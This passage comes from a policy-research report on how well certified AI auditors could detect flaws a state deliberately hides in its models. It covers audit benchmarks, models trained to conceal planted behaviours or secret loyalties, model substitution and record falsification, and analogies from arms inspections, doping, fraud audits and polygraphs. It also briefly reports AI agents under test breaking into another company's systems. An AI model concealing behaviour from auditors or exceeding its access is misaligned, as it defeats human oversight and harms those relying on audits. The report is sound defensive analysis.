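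The gain ranged from 7.3 points on conversation-trained models with the stronger training against confession to 0.36 points on document-trained models with the same training. The introspector named the behaviour in roughly 23% of its descriptions on three of the four types of model and about 9% on the fourth. The researchers suspect that models of the fourth type were too unlike the 520 examples.

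In the AuditBench experiments, that last type was one of the easier ones for the text-continuation tool, which succeeded in 82.6% of runs. The introspector gained most on the type that was hardest for Sheshadri and colleagues' agent. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different underlying models and scoring rules, but it suggests that test models do not have a fixed difficulty. An accrediting body therefore could not assume that an auditor who passed on models labeled "hard" would pass on the rest.

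### Flaws and false alarms in the test models

A low score may also reflect a fault in the test. If the builders failed to plant a behaviour properly, an auditor who reports nothing may be right. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check of 13 AuditBench models against criteria set in advance. Each model had to show its stated behaviour in more than half of its answers to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only 7 of the 13 passed.

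An auditor who found every behaviour that passed this check and none that failed it would score only 54%. The check does not overturn Sheshadri and colleagues' figures, because it was stricter than theirs and covered smaller versions of the models than those behind AuditBench's main results. But it suggests that part of the gap between an auditor's score and 100% may arise because the builders did not plant every flaw successfully. Before certifying any auditor, an accrediting body should have a second team confirm that each planted flaw appears under the intended conditions.

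AuditBench reports no false-alarm rate, but a later experiment gives some idea of how high one might be. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read a model's answers and either described its hidden behaviour or concluded that it had none. For an ordinary model with nothing planted, the auditor reached the correct conclusion in only 49% of attempts under one set of instructions to the model and 53% under another. When the instructions forbade the model to deny having a hidden goal, the auditor rarely concluded that it had no hidden behaviour.

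This auditor worked only from written answers and could not follow up on suspicions. Even so, an auditor that accuses about half of all sound models would have to catch well over half of the flawed ones for a government to learn anything from its accusations. The auditors with high scores on planted flaws reported elsewhere may be similarly prone to finding flaws in sound models.

In the same experiment, the auditor also examined models that the researchers had trained to imitate the suspects. The auditor needed fewer answers to identify the behaviour in the imitators than in the originals. That could be useful against a model that refuses to confess, since its imitator might not share the refusal. However, the researchers chose which version of each imitator to examine by using their knowledge of the true behaviour, which a real auditor would not have.

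### Stronger auditors and better briefings

Better auditing agents might find some of the flaws that concealment now hides. The AuditBench agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and often misused its tools. In two-thirds of the runs where it had the text-continuation tool without the helper, it never used the tool. It also failed to follow up on good evidence. In one case, a tool pointed to features of programming competitions in a model that cheats on impossible coding problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that such gaps may narrow as agents improve. In December 2025, Taylor and colleagues thought that people were still the better detectors.

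Experiments with newer agents suggest that an auditor's knowledge can matter as much as its capability. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the less restricted Grok 4.5 as auditors. With Petri, each auditor invented coding tasks that would tempt another model to cheat, and a panel of three other models scored the cheating from 1 to 10. The audited models had not been built to conceal anything.

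The two models under audit averaged 4.8 and 3.9 when Grok was the auditor, but scored close to the minimum when GPT-5.6 Sol was. A government that had hired only GPT-5.6 Sol would have thought the models far more honest than if it had hired only Grok.

The researchers then gave the auditors records of how the model under audit had behaved on an existing test of cheating. Scores rose for all four pairings of auditor and model, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of the improvement came from the short summary that introduced the test, which told the auditors what sort of cheating to look for and how it might arise. They did nearly as well when they read only that summary. This fits Marks's opinion that an auditor's work is mostly forming the right guess.

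Giving the auditors an existing software project to make their tasks more realistic lowered average scores in two pairings, from 4.8 to 1.3 and from 3.9 to 1.8. Slater and colleagues found that neither kind of help had a consistent effect on two other behaviours, going along with harmful instructions and giving in to a user who insists on a bad change, so the pattern may be limited to cheating. Each average is also based on only about 20 runs.

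If the pattern holds more widely, a tip about the kind of flaw to expect could help an auditor more than better tools would, much as inspectors in Iraq and Iran did best when outsiders had told them where to look. Certificates would also be harder to interpret, because an auditor that earned its score with a good briefing might find much less in a foreign model it had been told nothing about, even if the host had hidden nothing. The accrediting body should record exactly what the auditor knew beforehand and test it at least once with no hints.

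In the tests of harmful instructions, OpenAI's system blocked some of GPT-5.6 Sol's work after flagging the requests as a possible cybersecurity risk, and Slater and colleagues had to leave that auditor out of the analysis. A company could tighten such a filter after its agent was certified but before the inspection, and the agent would then be unable to repeat the audit it had passed.

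## Whether auditors see the model that matters

In each of those experiments, the auditors received the flawed model, even if the builders had mixed it with sound ones. A state could present a sound copy and use an altered one, leave a model off its declaration, limit access so much that the flaw no longer shows, or change the records that auditors rely on. Proficiency scores don't measure how likely a state is to do any of this, because in a test the accrediting body controls the models, access and records that the host would control in an inspection.

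### The weakest check sets the limit

Baker and colleagues break the verification of an AI agreement into four claims that inspectors would have to check:

- The host did the computing work it declared, with the models and data it declared.
- The declared models have the properties that the rules require.
- The known data centres did no other large-scale work.
- The host has no hidden data centres.

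Skill at finding flaws helps mainly in checking the claim about the models' properties. Because the host chooses how to cheat, Baker and colleagues treat the lowest of the four detection rates as roughly the rate for the whole system. However, a state might also combine small violations of several kinds.

Suppose inspectors would catch a false declaration 50% of the time, a flaw in a declared model 40%, undeclared work in a known data centre 30% and a hidden data centre 10%. The host would build a hidden data centre because it is the least likely to be caught. Better auditors might catch the flaw in a declared model 80% of the time, but the host's chance of getting caught would still be 10%. Better auditors would raise that chance only if inspectors could catch every other kind of cheating more than 40% of the time.

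### Matching the audited model to the one in use

Inspectors could use a hash, a short string computed from a file, to compare two copies of a model without seeing either. Changing even one number in the file changes the hash. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that would hash the model's weights and the code that runs it, then sign the result with a secret key stored on the chip. The chips would do this during the audit and again in ordinary use, and matching hashes would show that the model was the same. This would happen in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the hardware that is meant to stop even its owner from interfering. *Attestable Audits* (2025) extends the idea to users, who would receive a signed confirmation that they were talking to the audited model.

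In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart considered this method mostly solved in principle and one to four years from readiness. On Nvidia's H100, then a leading AI chip, the protection worked on only one chip at a time, although large models run on many. Nvidia had not designed it to resist advanced physical attacks, and the inspected state would have the chips in its own buildings. If it extracted the secret key, it could sign a false report that the models matched.

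Baker and colleagues are also wary of security features built into chips. Individual researchers with small budgets have defeated the features in leading companies' chips, and Intel reported 55 weaknesses found in 2024 in its own protective technologies and those of its rival AMD. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in the hardware itself after production, and replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

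Without trusted hardware, auditors could compare the audited model's answers with those of the model in public use, but current methods produce both false alarms and misses. According to *CertClaim* (2026), many of them check a service against the claimed model in only one configuration, so they wrongly flag an honest provider that changes its deployment. Methods that look for a model's "fingerprint" could miss a secret loyalty that a state had fine-tuned into its declared model, because a modified version still resembles the claimed model more than any other. According to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), a provider can also hide subtle differences between related models by changing their instructions or editing their answers.

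Checks on public products also miss models that a state uses only inside its own ministries or laboratories. A host might also recognise auditors by their questions or internet addresses and route their queries to a different model.

The hashes would also differ if an honest developer changed the model between outside testing and release, as developers often do. Scher and Thiergart suggest a secure log of changes, which could show that the released model differs only slightly from the audited one. But even a slight change may introduce a flaw, so governments would need to agree which changes require a new audit.

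A model's name is not enough to show that auditors tested the model that matters. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes how a company that hosts a freely available model can serve a modified or substituted one under the same name. A checklist in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026), written for European AI law, could be a starting point for an agreement. If two systems count as the same, the documentation would record why, which audit evidence carries over, how long it remains valid and what triggers a new check. Otherwise, the evidence would not carry over and the second system would need its own assessment.

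### Finding undeclared models

Inspectors could look for undeclared models by accounting for chip time, much as UNSCOM accounted for growth medium in Iraq. They would add up the hours a data centre's chips could have run, subtract the hours its declared work needed, and ask what the chips did in the remaining hours. Sensors could measure the power the chips draw. Inspectors could also repeat random segments of the declared work on trusted chips to check that the host had not invented it.

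If the accounts for a data centre with 100,000 chips are accurate to within 5%, they could miss the equivalent of 5,000 chips running full time. Baker and colleagues define large-scale AI work as thousands of chips running for several months, so a prohibited project could fit within that margin of error. They conclude that such sensors suit agreements in which a relatively small share of undeclared computing is tolerable.

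Honest hosts will also leave gaps in their declarations. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, and Scher and Thiergart describe a training run declared as 10<sup>25</sup> operations that actually took one and a half times as many. A third of the work would be missing from the declaration even though the host had hidden nothing.

Chip accounting is also poorly suited to finding small changes to a model. Fine-tuning a finished model usually takes far less computing than building one, and Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for large-scale work. Inspectors might be able to rule out that a state had secretly built a second model as large as the declared one, and still miss a secretly altered copy of the declared model.

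To find hidden data centres, inspectors would have to track chips from the factory to the end of their use. They could check a random sample of chips. If a state had secretly moved 1% of the chips registered at a large site, inspectors who looked for 300 of them at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. This takes little skill, but it cannot reveal chips that were never registered. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart knew of no central tracking of the millions of existing AI chips. New chips would be easier to track, because fewer than 20 plants made the most advanced kinds.

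*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a strict treaty led by the United States and China. Nobody could keep chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Registers and inspections need no new technology, so the obstacle is political. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the will to adopt the treaty.

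### Syria's chemical weapons declaration

Syria shows how long a state can maintain an incomplete declaration despite scrutiny by skilled analysts. It joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013, under threat of air strikes after a chemical attack on the outskirts of Damascus, and declared weapons at 26 locations (Associated Press, *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). An international operation then removed and destroyed most of the known arsenal. In April 2014, several governments questioned whether the declaration was complete, and the OPCW sent a team of experts to check it (OPCW, 2023).

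Chemical analysis gave the team good reasons for doubt. A sample from a site at Barzah contained a chemical that, according to the laboratory reports, could have formed when a substance in the treaty's most tightly controlled category broke down in water. Al-Bab (2020), a blog that follows the OPCW's reports, noted that Syria still had not explained it adequately two years later. In late 2020, inspectors sampled several large containers, and analysis detected a chemical warfare agent, according to UN Geneva (2021).

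The laboratories' results helped to show that the declaration was wrong but could not show where the missing weapons were. By October 2024, the team had 26 unresolved issues and Syria had amended its declaration 20 times, according to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group. The treaty's members had suspended Syria's rights in 2021, but pressure on Syria had not produced the missing weapons. In its report for the month to 23 January 2026, OPCW still could not consider the declaration accurate and complete.

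Syria's new government opened sites to inspectors after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets in May 2026, a find that the UN's top disarmament official called a "momentous discovery". According to the article, the new government said it had arranged 32 inspection visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents.

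*Syria says Assad-era chemical weapons remnants found* (Karabacak, 2026) reports that Syria counted 54 aerial bombs and 25 surface-to-surface munitions, which resembled those used in attacks in 2017 and 2013. By September, the authorities had destroyed at least 42 bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). The search may be far from over, because the OPCW suspects there are about 100 sites beyond the 26 originally declared. Russia's delegate to the Security Council questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame.

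Better chemical analysis would probably not have exposed the bombs much sooner, because a laboratory cannot test a sample that nobody could collect. Likewise, an AI auditor could not test a model that the state had not declared.

The case also makes unexplained gaps harder to interpret, because the gaps in Syria's accounts concealed weapons, while those in Iraq's in 2003 did not mean that stockpiles remained. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous findings about AI in steps, from requests for clarification through more intrusive checks to a temporary pause in the use of a data centre and partial penalties. The OPCW's team spent years asking for clarification. A treaty that set a deadline for each step would at least stop a state from answering questions indefinitely without opening its sites.

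### How deep the access must be

An auditor can have the right model and still see too little of it. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how an auditor's success depends on its access, the number of questions it may ask and its computing power. They simulated the auditor with small neural networks trained for three tasks, and gave each network the audited model's answers first, then its scores, then more and more of its internal layers, starting with those nearest the output.

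In the task closest to deception by a host, the developer sometimes answered an auditor's question with the model's response to a different input, and the auditor had to spot the false answers. The auditor's level of access was decisive, because the layers nearest the input helped most and the auditor could reach them only at the deepest level.

By contrast, when the auditor had to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people, the number of questions and the amount of computing power mattered more than access. When it had to detect lies by four large language models, most of the benefit of access came with the first internal layer it saw. Deeper access did not always help it detect kinds of lies it had not trained on.

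Governments could therefore give up access to a model's internals in exchange for more questions or computing power in some audits, but they should be reluctant to if they suspect the host of tampering with answers. The evidence for this is limited because the tampering experiment used 1,500 small classifiers, not language models. The host may also be able to fake the internal readings if its machines supply them.

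Deep access needs little new technology, and Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections can often replace technical checks that are not ready. But developers must agree to give auditors this access. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices. They could examine only seven questions agreed beforehand, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

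They also could not question the main model involved in the breach. These limits applied to researchers whom OpenAI had let in after an acknowledged incident, in its own country. A government hiding a flaw from a rival would have much stronger reasons to impose them. A test that supplies the model would not show how well the researchers could work without it.

### Altered records and the Sochi laboratory

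Auditors often depend on a developer's records to learn what went into a model and how it scored on earlier tests. Chips with the right security features could sign a certificate for each piece of work, so that a host could not later change the record. Baker and colleagues outline a system that would also stop a host from deleting certificates or failing to make them, but some of its security problems remain unsolved. Alternatively, inspectors could check the records by rerunning parts of the training. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought this method was one to five years away. A host might also forge the record of a training run that never took place, which inspectors would need further tests to catch.

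In the Russian doping scandal, a state corrupted both the evidence and the records. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) accredits the laboratories that test athletes' urine. In May 2016, it asked Professor Richard McLaren to investigate allegations by Grigory Rodchenkov, the former director of the WADA-accredited laboratory in Moscow. The allegations concerned the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, where a satellite laboratory, also accredited by WADA, tested the samples.

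McLaren (2016) concluded in *The independent person report* that Russia's Ministry of Sport had directed the manipulation, with the active help of the security service (the FSB) and both laboratories. Some of the accredited staff were part of the scheme, so the state was not simply evading honest analysts.

At the Sochi Olympics, Russian officials swapped athletes' urine samples for clean ones. An official learned during the day which athletes inspectors would test, which left time for frozen clean urine to thaw before the swap that night. Heating it could have damaged the sample, according to a passage from McLaren quoted in Sports Integrity Initiative's *The trouble with Ostarine*. A chemist who tested the substitute would have been right to report no drugs in it. A state could similarly give AI auditors a sound copy of a flawed model, and advance notice would help it do so. Inspectors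 could reduce that advantage by choosing models at random and at short notice.

The Moscow laboratory used a different method, which the Citizens Commission's *Sample Swapping* describes in notes on McLaren's reports. Staff sent every positive result from the first screening, with the athlete's name, to the deputy minister, who replied "QUARANTINE" or "SAVE". If the reply was "SAVE", staff reported a negative result to WADA and falsified the laboratory's own records to match.

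This method needed capable chemists, because the ministry could protect an athlete only after the laboratory had detected the drug. A proficiency test that found the laboratory competent could therefore have been right, but accreditation did not ensure that the laboratory would report what it found. The risk for AI would be greatest if the host's own certified auditors did the audits, because they could tell the state which flaws outsiders were likely to notice and leave those flaws out of their report.

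The scheme's organisers also adapted to WADA's rule changes and surprise interventions, and after the Games they swapped samples in Moscow about once a month, as FasterSkier reported from McLaren's second report. A former insider began to expose the scheme more than two years after the Games. Investigators then found supporting evidence in the sample bottles and on computer drives, so forensic skill helped once somebody had told them what to look for.

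### If hardware checks closed the gap

A supporter of certificates might reply that all this is a temporary engineering problem. If inspectors could prove which model a state used, and account for its chips, the auditor's skill would be the main uncertainty left. Baker and colleagues give this reply some support. They describe six layers of verification, each of which, if complete, could check compliance without the others:

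| Layer | How it would work | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of the models, data and code they run | Inspectors may not trust the suppliers, and hardware flaws are hard to repair |
| Network taps | Devices copy a sample of the data passing between chips | Complete coverage needs redesigned hardware beside the chips |
| Power and other sensors | Readings show whether the chips did more work than declared | The readings are imprecise, and accurate accounts may need a sensor for every chip |
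| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations in regular private meetings with inspectors | Success depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistent answers may expose a violation | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Governments use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Other governments may be unable to check the findings |

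The layers can reinforce one another. A state would need engineers to tamper with its chips, and any of them might talk to an inspector. Baker and colleagues suggest a plausible answer to every technical difficulty they identify.

Scher and Thiergart also support the reply's point about the auditor's skill. They see securing an AI test as a fairly narrow technical problem, but think making it measure the right thing will take long scientific work. Inspectors could have proof that they had the right model and still fail to draw out its full ability. In the example with four detection rates, if every other check reached 90%, the auditors' 40% would determine the host's risk of getting caught. Each point they gained, up to 90%, would raise that risk, so a certificate that predicted their success against concealment would be very valuable.

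But the six layers are mostly proposals. When Baker and colleagues wrote in July 2025, engineers still had to build many of the devices for the three technical layers, test them and have skilled opponents attack them. The layers that rely on people are closer to ready, but how well they work is unclear. Sochi is a discouraging precedent for them, because a ministry, a security service and two laboratories kept the scheme going until an insider spoke out.

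AI projects may also come to need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the work, which would leave fewer potential whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, including 85 core contributors.

Even complete success with chips would leave small violations possible. Baker and colleagues doubt that sensors could catch them, because small violations could fit within the margin of error. They also doubt that whistleblower schemes could, because so few people need to know about the violations. Full records from the chips or taps on all the traffic between them might work, but these are among the hardest measures to build. Until they exist, the supporter's reply holds better for a large secret training project than for a hidden loyalty fine-tuned into a copy of an approved model.

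Governments could reduce the problem by agreeing to verify only a narrow claim. Baker and colleagues note that this lets inspectors skip some checks. For example, to verify that the model a state offers to foreign customers is the one auditors approved, inspectors need to compare two copies, not search the country for hidden chips. An auditor's certificate would be more useful under such an agreement than under a ban on dangerous models anywhere in the state, but the agreement would not cover models the state kept for itself.

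## How certified inspectors in other fields fare against deception

Even with proof of which model a state uses, a government would still need to know how much of an auditor's tested skill remains when someone hides the flaw. Arms-control records seldom show this, because nobody knows how many violations inspectors missed. Financial auditors, airport screeners and polygraph examiners also face people who hide things, and researchers and investigators have measured some of their failures.

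### Financial auditors and fraud

The outside accountants who audit a company qualify through professional examinations and supervised work. They look for misstatements in the accounts. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards auditors follow in many countries, classes a misstatement as fraud if it is intentional and as error if it is not. Its revised fraud standard, *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025), applies to audits of periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. The board accepts that auditors are more likely to miss a material misstatement, one serious enough to matter to people who rely on the accounts, when it comes from fraud than from error.

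People who commit fraud may forge documents, leave transactions out of the books or lie to the auditor, and collusion can make false evidence look convincing. The IAASB warns that procedures that find errors well may fail to find fraud. The risk of missing fraud is higher when managers commit it, because they can alter records and override the controls that would stop other employees. A state that hides flaws is in a similar position to those managers, since it supplies the records and decides who may see them.

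*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for fraud investigators, covers 2,402 cases that its members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. External auditors were the first to detect about 2% of the frauds. Tips exposed 43%, more than half of them from employees, and the companies' internal auditors found 15%. The culprits made no attempt at concealment in only 11% of cases.

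The 2% is external auditors' share of the frauds that somebody found, not their detection rate. They usually visit once a year, and a typical fraud lasted 12 months before detection. Auditors who could have caught 30% of these frauds would be credited with only 2% if someone else usually found them first. Some victims may have had no external auditor. The median loss was also only $104,000, about 0.2% of annual revenue at a $50 million company, and auditors don't design their work to find sums that size. The frauds that external auditors found had a median loss of more than $300,000.

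ACFE's figures on seniority are better evidence for the board's claim about managers. Frauds by employees lasted a median of 8 months, those by managers 14, and those by owners and executives 23. Owners and executives also stole more than three times as much per month as employees did, which should have made their frauds easier to notice. Undiscovered frauds are missing from these figures and may well have lasted longest.

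The board revised the standard in response to public concern about auditors' role in detecting fraud (IAASB, 2025). The standard requires more than general competence. Audit teams must discuss how managers could commit and conceal a fraud, investigate documents that may not be authentic, and have any specialised skills the work requires. An accrediting body for AI auditors could similarly make detecting concealment a separate qualification. But none of the figures above comes from testing the same auditors on both errors and frauds, so they are evidence of a gap but give little idea of its size.

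### Covert tests at American airports

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens air passengers in the United States. By law, its officers must pass an annual evaluation of the knowledge and skills the job requires in order to keep their jobs. Investigators from its parent department, Homeland Security, have tested them under harder conditions by trying, unannounced, to take banned items through checkpoints.

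The Washington Times (2015) reported in June that officers had failed 67 of 70 such tests with weapons or simulated explosives, a detection rate of about 4%. American inspectors had a similar rate against laboratory tampering in Project Cloud Gap. With 70 tests, the true rate could be from about 1.5% to 12%.

The figure came from the press, and no official one is available to check it against. John Roth, the department's inspector general, completed a report on covert tests that September, but Roth (2015) told a House committee that the validated results were secret. The Washington Times (2015) reported that he called the results of tests at eight airports "disappointing and troubling". In *Examining Management Practices and Misconduct at TSA*, Roth (2016) again described the results as troubling, both for officers and for the software in body scanners.

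The testers who got past the checkpoints were Roth's auditors, who had no special knowledge or training. This undercut the department's first explanation for the failures. A well-funded group with time to study the equipment would presumably do at least as well.

Roth's office had tested the whole checkpoint, and he blamed technology and procedures as well as human error. TSA's account, which the blog emptywheel quotes, adds time pressure, procedures so complex that they overloaded officers, and a lack of training in what the equipment could not detect. An officer's certificate could therefore be accurate and still predict poorly what the checkpoint would catch. The same applies to an AI auditor who has to work with the host's computers and within the host's time limits.

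TSA was apparently not surprised, because its internal covert tests had already produced similar failures, according to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*. One adversarial test had predicted the result of another, while the officers had presumably passed their annual evaluations. This is some of the best evidence that a certificate should include tests against an opponent.

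The airport evidence doesn't show how well scores on cooperative tests carry over to deception, because there is no matching cooperative score for the same checkpoints. Airport officers also have seconds to judge each bag, while AI auditors may have weeks to examine a model and can go back to anything that puzzles them.

### The polygraph

A polygraph records bodily reactions, such as changes in pulse and sweating, while an examiner asks questions. The examiner usually compares reactions to questions about the offence with reactions to other questions to judge whether the person is lying. US agencies have used polygraphs to investigate particular crimes and to screen staff for spies.

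*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (National Research Council, 2003) reviewed the evidence on polygraph accuracy. Its accuracy index can be read as the chance that the test rates a randomly chosen liar as more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The median was 0.86 across 52 sets of laboratory data, covering 3,099 examinations, and 0.89 across seven sets of data from real investigations. In most of the laboratory studies, volunteers committed a mock crime and then denied it.

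Those figures implied that examiners' laboratory skill carried over completely to real suspects, but the committee did not believe it. Researchers could study only real cases where they later learned the truth, often through a confession, and suspects who fail a polygraph are more likely to face the questioning that leads to one. Guilty people who passed would therefore tend to be missing from the data. Examiners also knew about the case beforehand, so their expectations could influence the result. The committee concluded that both sets of studies overstated accuracy in practice, but could not say by how much.

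AI auditors' field records would have the same bias. A government that judged the auditors by the flaws that later came to light would miss any flaws a state had kept hidden, so the auditors would look better than they were.

Results also varied widely between studies, with examiners catching anywhere from 43% to 100% of liars when they wrongly accused about 10% of truthful people. The committee found that the type of test, the quality of the study and several other factors explained little of this variation. A certificate that reported only the average would not show that uncertainty.

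Some of the experiments taught guilty volunteers to distort their reactions. Charles Honts and colleagues found that brief training in physical techniques, alone or combined with mental ones, substantially reduced the chance of detection. The National Research Council wanted other laboratories to confirm this, because most of the evidence came from one group of researchers, the crimes were staged, and most of the studies used researchers or their assistants as examiners. It found no research on highly motivated, extensively trained people, the people agencies most need to catch. Its committee thought it reasonable to expect foreign intelligence services to train their agents to pass.

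The same techniques sometimes made innocent people who tried them look more deceptive. An honest host state could make a similar mistake, for instance by tidying its records before an inspection, which auditors might take for concealment.

Screening staff with a polygraph is harder than investigating a crime, because the examiner doesn't know what the person may be hiding and has to ask general questions. In one experiment that imitated screening, examiners failed to identify 66% of the guilty participants. Spies are also so rare that, in a hypothetical example from a National Research Council committee, a test with an accuracy index of 0.90 classified 99.5% of employees correctly and still passed 8 out of 10 spies. The committee warned that officials who trusted the polygraph too much might relax other precautions, and concluded that the test was not accurate enough to rely on in screening.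 Its conclusions were specific to the Department of Energy's laboratories, but it thought they probably applied elsewhere.

The polygraph may be an unusually pessimistic comparison, because the reactions it records have causes other than lying and people can partly control them. An AI auditor has more evidence to work with and can often repeat a test or reproduce the bad behaviour. Probes that look for signs of dishonesty in a model's internal activity are more like a polygraph, and in the UK sandbagging game, harmless oddities caused them to give false readings.

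### Targets that seldom appear

Inspectors do worse when there is little to find, even if nobody is trying to deceive them. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target in a simulated baggage-screening task. The searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. A government that saw an auditor's detection rate fall this much might easily attribute it to concealment.

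When targets are rare, searchers examine less of the image before deciding that nothing is there, as *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* explains, and this causes many of the misses. Searchers may also come to demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm.

A change in that standard of evidence could produce nearly the same figures with no loss of skill. Suppose an inspector gives each item a suspicion score, and the scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless items and 3 for dangerous ones. An inspector who flags any item scoring above 1.5 will miss about 7% of dangerous items and wrongly flag about 7% of harmless ones. Raising the threshold to 2.5 increases misses to 31% and reduces false alarms to 0.6%. A detection rate from a cooperative test is therefore hard to apply to real audits unless the false-alarm rate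 stays the same.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites studies in which even trained radiologists and airport security officers missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. At the paper's incidence rate, about 115 in every 100,000 Australians screened in a year would have breast cancer, so a test in which half the scans showed cancer would contain more than 400 times as many cancers as the same number of routine scans. AuditBench is even further from ordinary practice because it has no sound models.

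When people look for two kinds of target at once, they miss the rarer kind more often. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* replicated this pattern in a continuous task. Auditors who mostly see flattery and careless errors might similarly become worse at noticing a secret loyalty.

Researchers have found the low-prevalence effect hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, which included slowing people down and having them work in pairs. The only one that helped was giving searchers bursts of frequent targets with feedback on their answers, and it also increased false alarms. Putting known cancers among ordinary breast scans was no better than having two people read each scan. These results are a reason to doubt that slipping test models into auditors' normal work would do much to improve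 their performance, though it would still measure it. Work on planted targets continues, as in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

### Separating concealment, rarity and awareness of the test

The airport comparison changed three things at once, while the polygraph and search experiments each changed only one:

| Comparison | Did concealment increase? | Did targets become rarer? | Did inspectors stop knowing it was a test? |
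|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and error in company audits | Yes | Possibly | No, both were real audits |
| Covert airport tests and annual evaluations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Polygraphs with and without trained evasion | Yes | No | No |
| Searches with 1% and 50% targets | No | Yes | No |

Rarity is the only cause with a clear estimate, the 23-point rise in misses that Wolfe and colleagues found. If it had the same effect at airports, it would account for less than a third of the 96% failure rate. The rest would have to come from concealment, poor equipment and procedures, and officers not knowing that they were being tested, but the airport results don't show how much each contributed. The polygraph experiments better isolate the effect of active evasion, which was substantial, but they involved staged crimes and little training.

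None of the four comparisons isolates the effect of knowing about a test. That knowledge probably affects inspectors in two ways. They may try harder when a certificate is at stake, and they keep looking for longer because they know a test is likely to contain something to find. Roth (2015) told senators that airport officers spend long hours on tedious tasks that need constant vigilance, and that complacency can do great harm. An announced evaluation removes much of the tedium.

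The audit games showed that concealment affects both human and AI auditors. The rarity of flaws is probably a problem for human auditors, who might examine dozens of sound models in a row, but nobody has measured this in audits that last weeks and follow a written plan. An AI agent doesn't get bored, and its operator can start each audit with a copy that has no memory of earlier ones, so its expectations come from its training and instructions. An agent told to find a hidden behaviour may assume there is one, which could help explain why an AI auditor in an earlier experiment wrongly suspected an ordinary model in about half of its attempts. For such an agent, the main problem with rare flaws would be false accusations. Developers might correct this by training it on many sound models, but that could make it give up too quickly.

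An AI agent could also perform better in a test than in real work without trying harder. Its operator might give it more computing time when a certificate is at stake, or it might detect the traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves in test models. The accrediting body could control computing time by running the agent itself, with the same limits that apply in real audits.

To measure each effect separately, the body would need to test the same auditors with common and rare flaws, with and without an opposing team, and with and without warning. Rare flaws add a lot of work, because auditors have to examine many sound models for each flawed one. Human teams that spend weeks on each model could not examine that many, but an AI agent probably could. Sheshadri and colleagues' agent completed more than 11,000 investigations for AuditBench.

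## What a rival government can infer from a certificate

Suppose a certified auditor has examined the model that a host state put forward and found nothing wrong. The rival government wants to know how likely it is that the state is still hiding a flaw. That depends on how suspicious the government was beforehand, which has nothing to do with the auditor, and on how often such an auditor would miss a hidden flaw, which the certificate only partly measures.

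### A clean report and an alarm

The figures in this example are invented. The rival government puts the chance that the host is hiding a flaw at 20%. The auditor's certificate gives a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Of 1,000 host states in the same position, 200 would be hiding a flaw and 800 would not.

If the certified rates held in real audits, the auditors would flag 180 of the 200 concealing states and miss 20. They would wrongly flag 40 of the 800 honest states and clear 760. Of the 780 clean reports, 20 would be wrong, so a clean report would lower the probability of a hidden flaw from 20% to 2.6%.

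Now let the carry-over be 0.4, so that auditors who examine the flawed model detect the flaw 0.4 × 90% = 36% of the time. Let the chance that they examine the relevant model at all be 0.6, because the state may substitute a sound copy or leave the flawed model off its declaration. When they examine a sound model instead, they raise an alarm only by mistake, 5% of the time. The chance that a concealing state sets off an alarm is then

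0.6 × 0.36 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.216 + 0.020 = 23.6%.

The auditors would flag about 47 of the 200 concealing states and clear about 153, while the results for honest states would not change. Of the 913 clean reports, 153 (16.7%) would be wrong, and 47 of the 87 alarms (54%) would be correct.

| | Certificate at face value | With both corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a concealing state sets off an alarm | 90% | 23.6% |
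| Probability of a hidden flaw after a clean report | 2.6% | 16.7% |
| Probability of a hidden flaw after an alarm | 82% | 54% |

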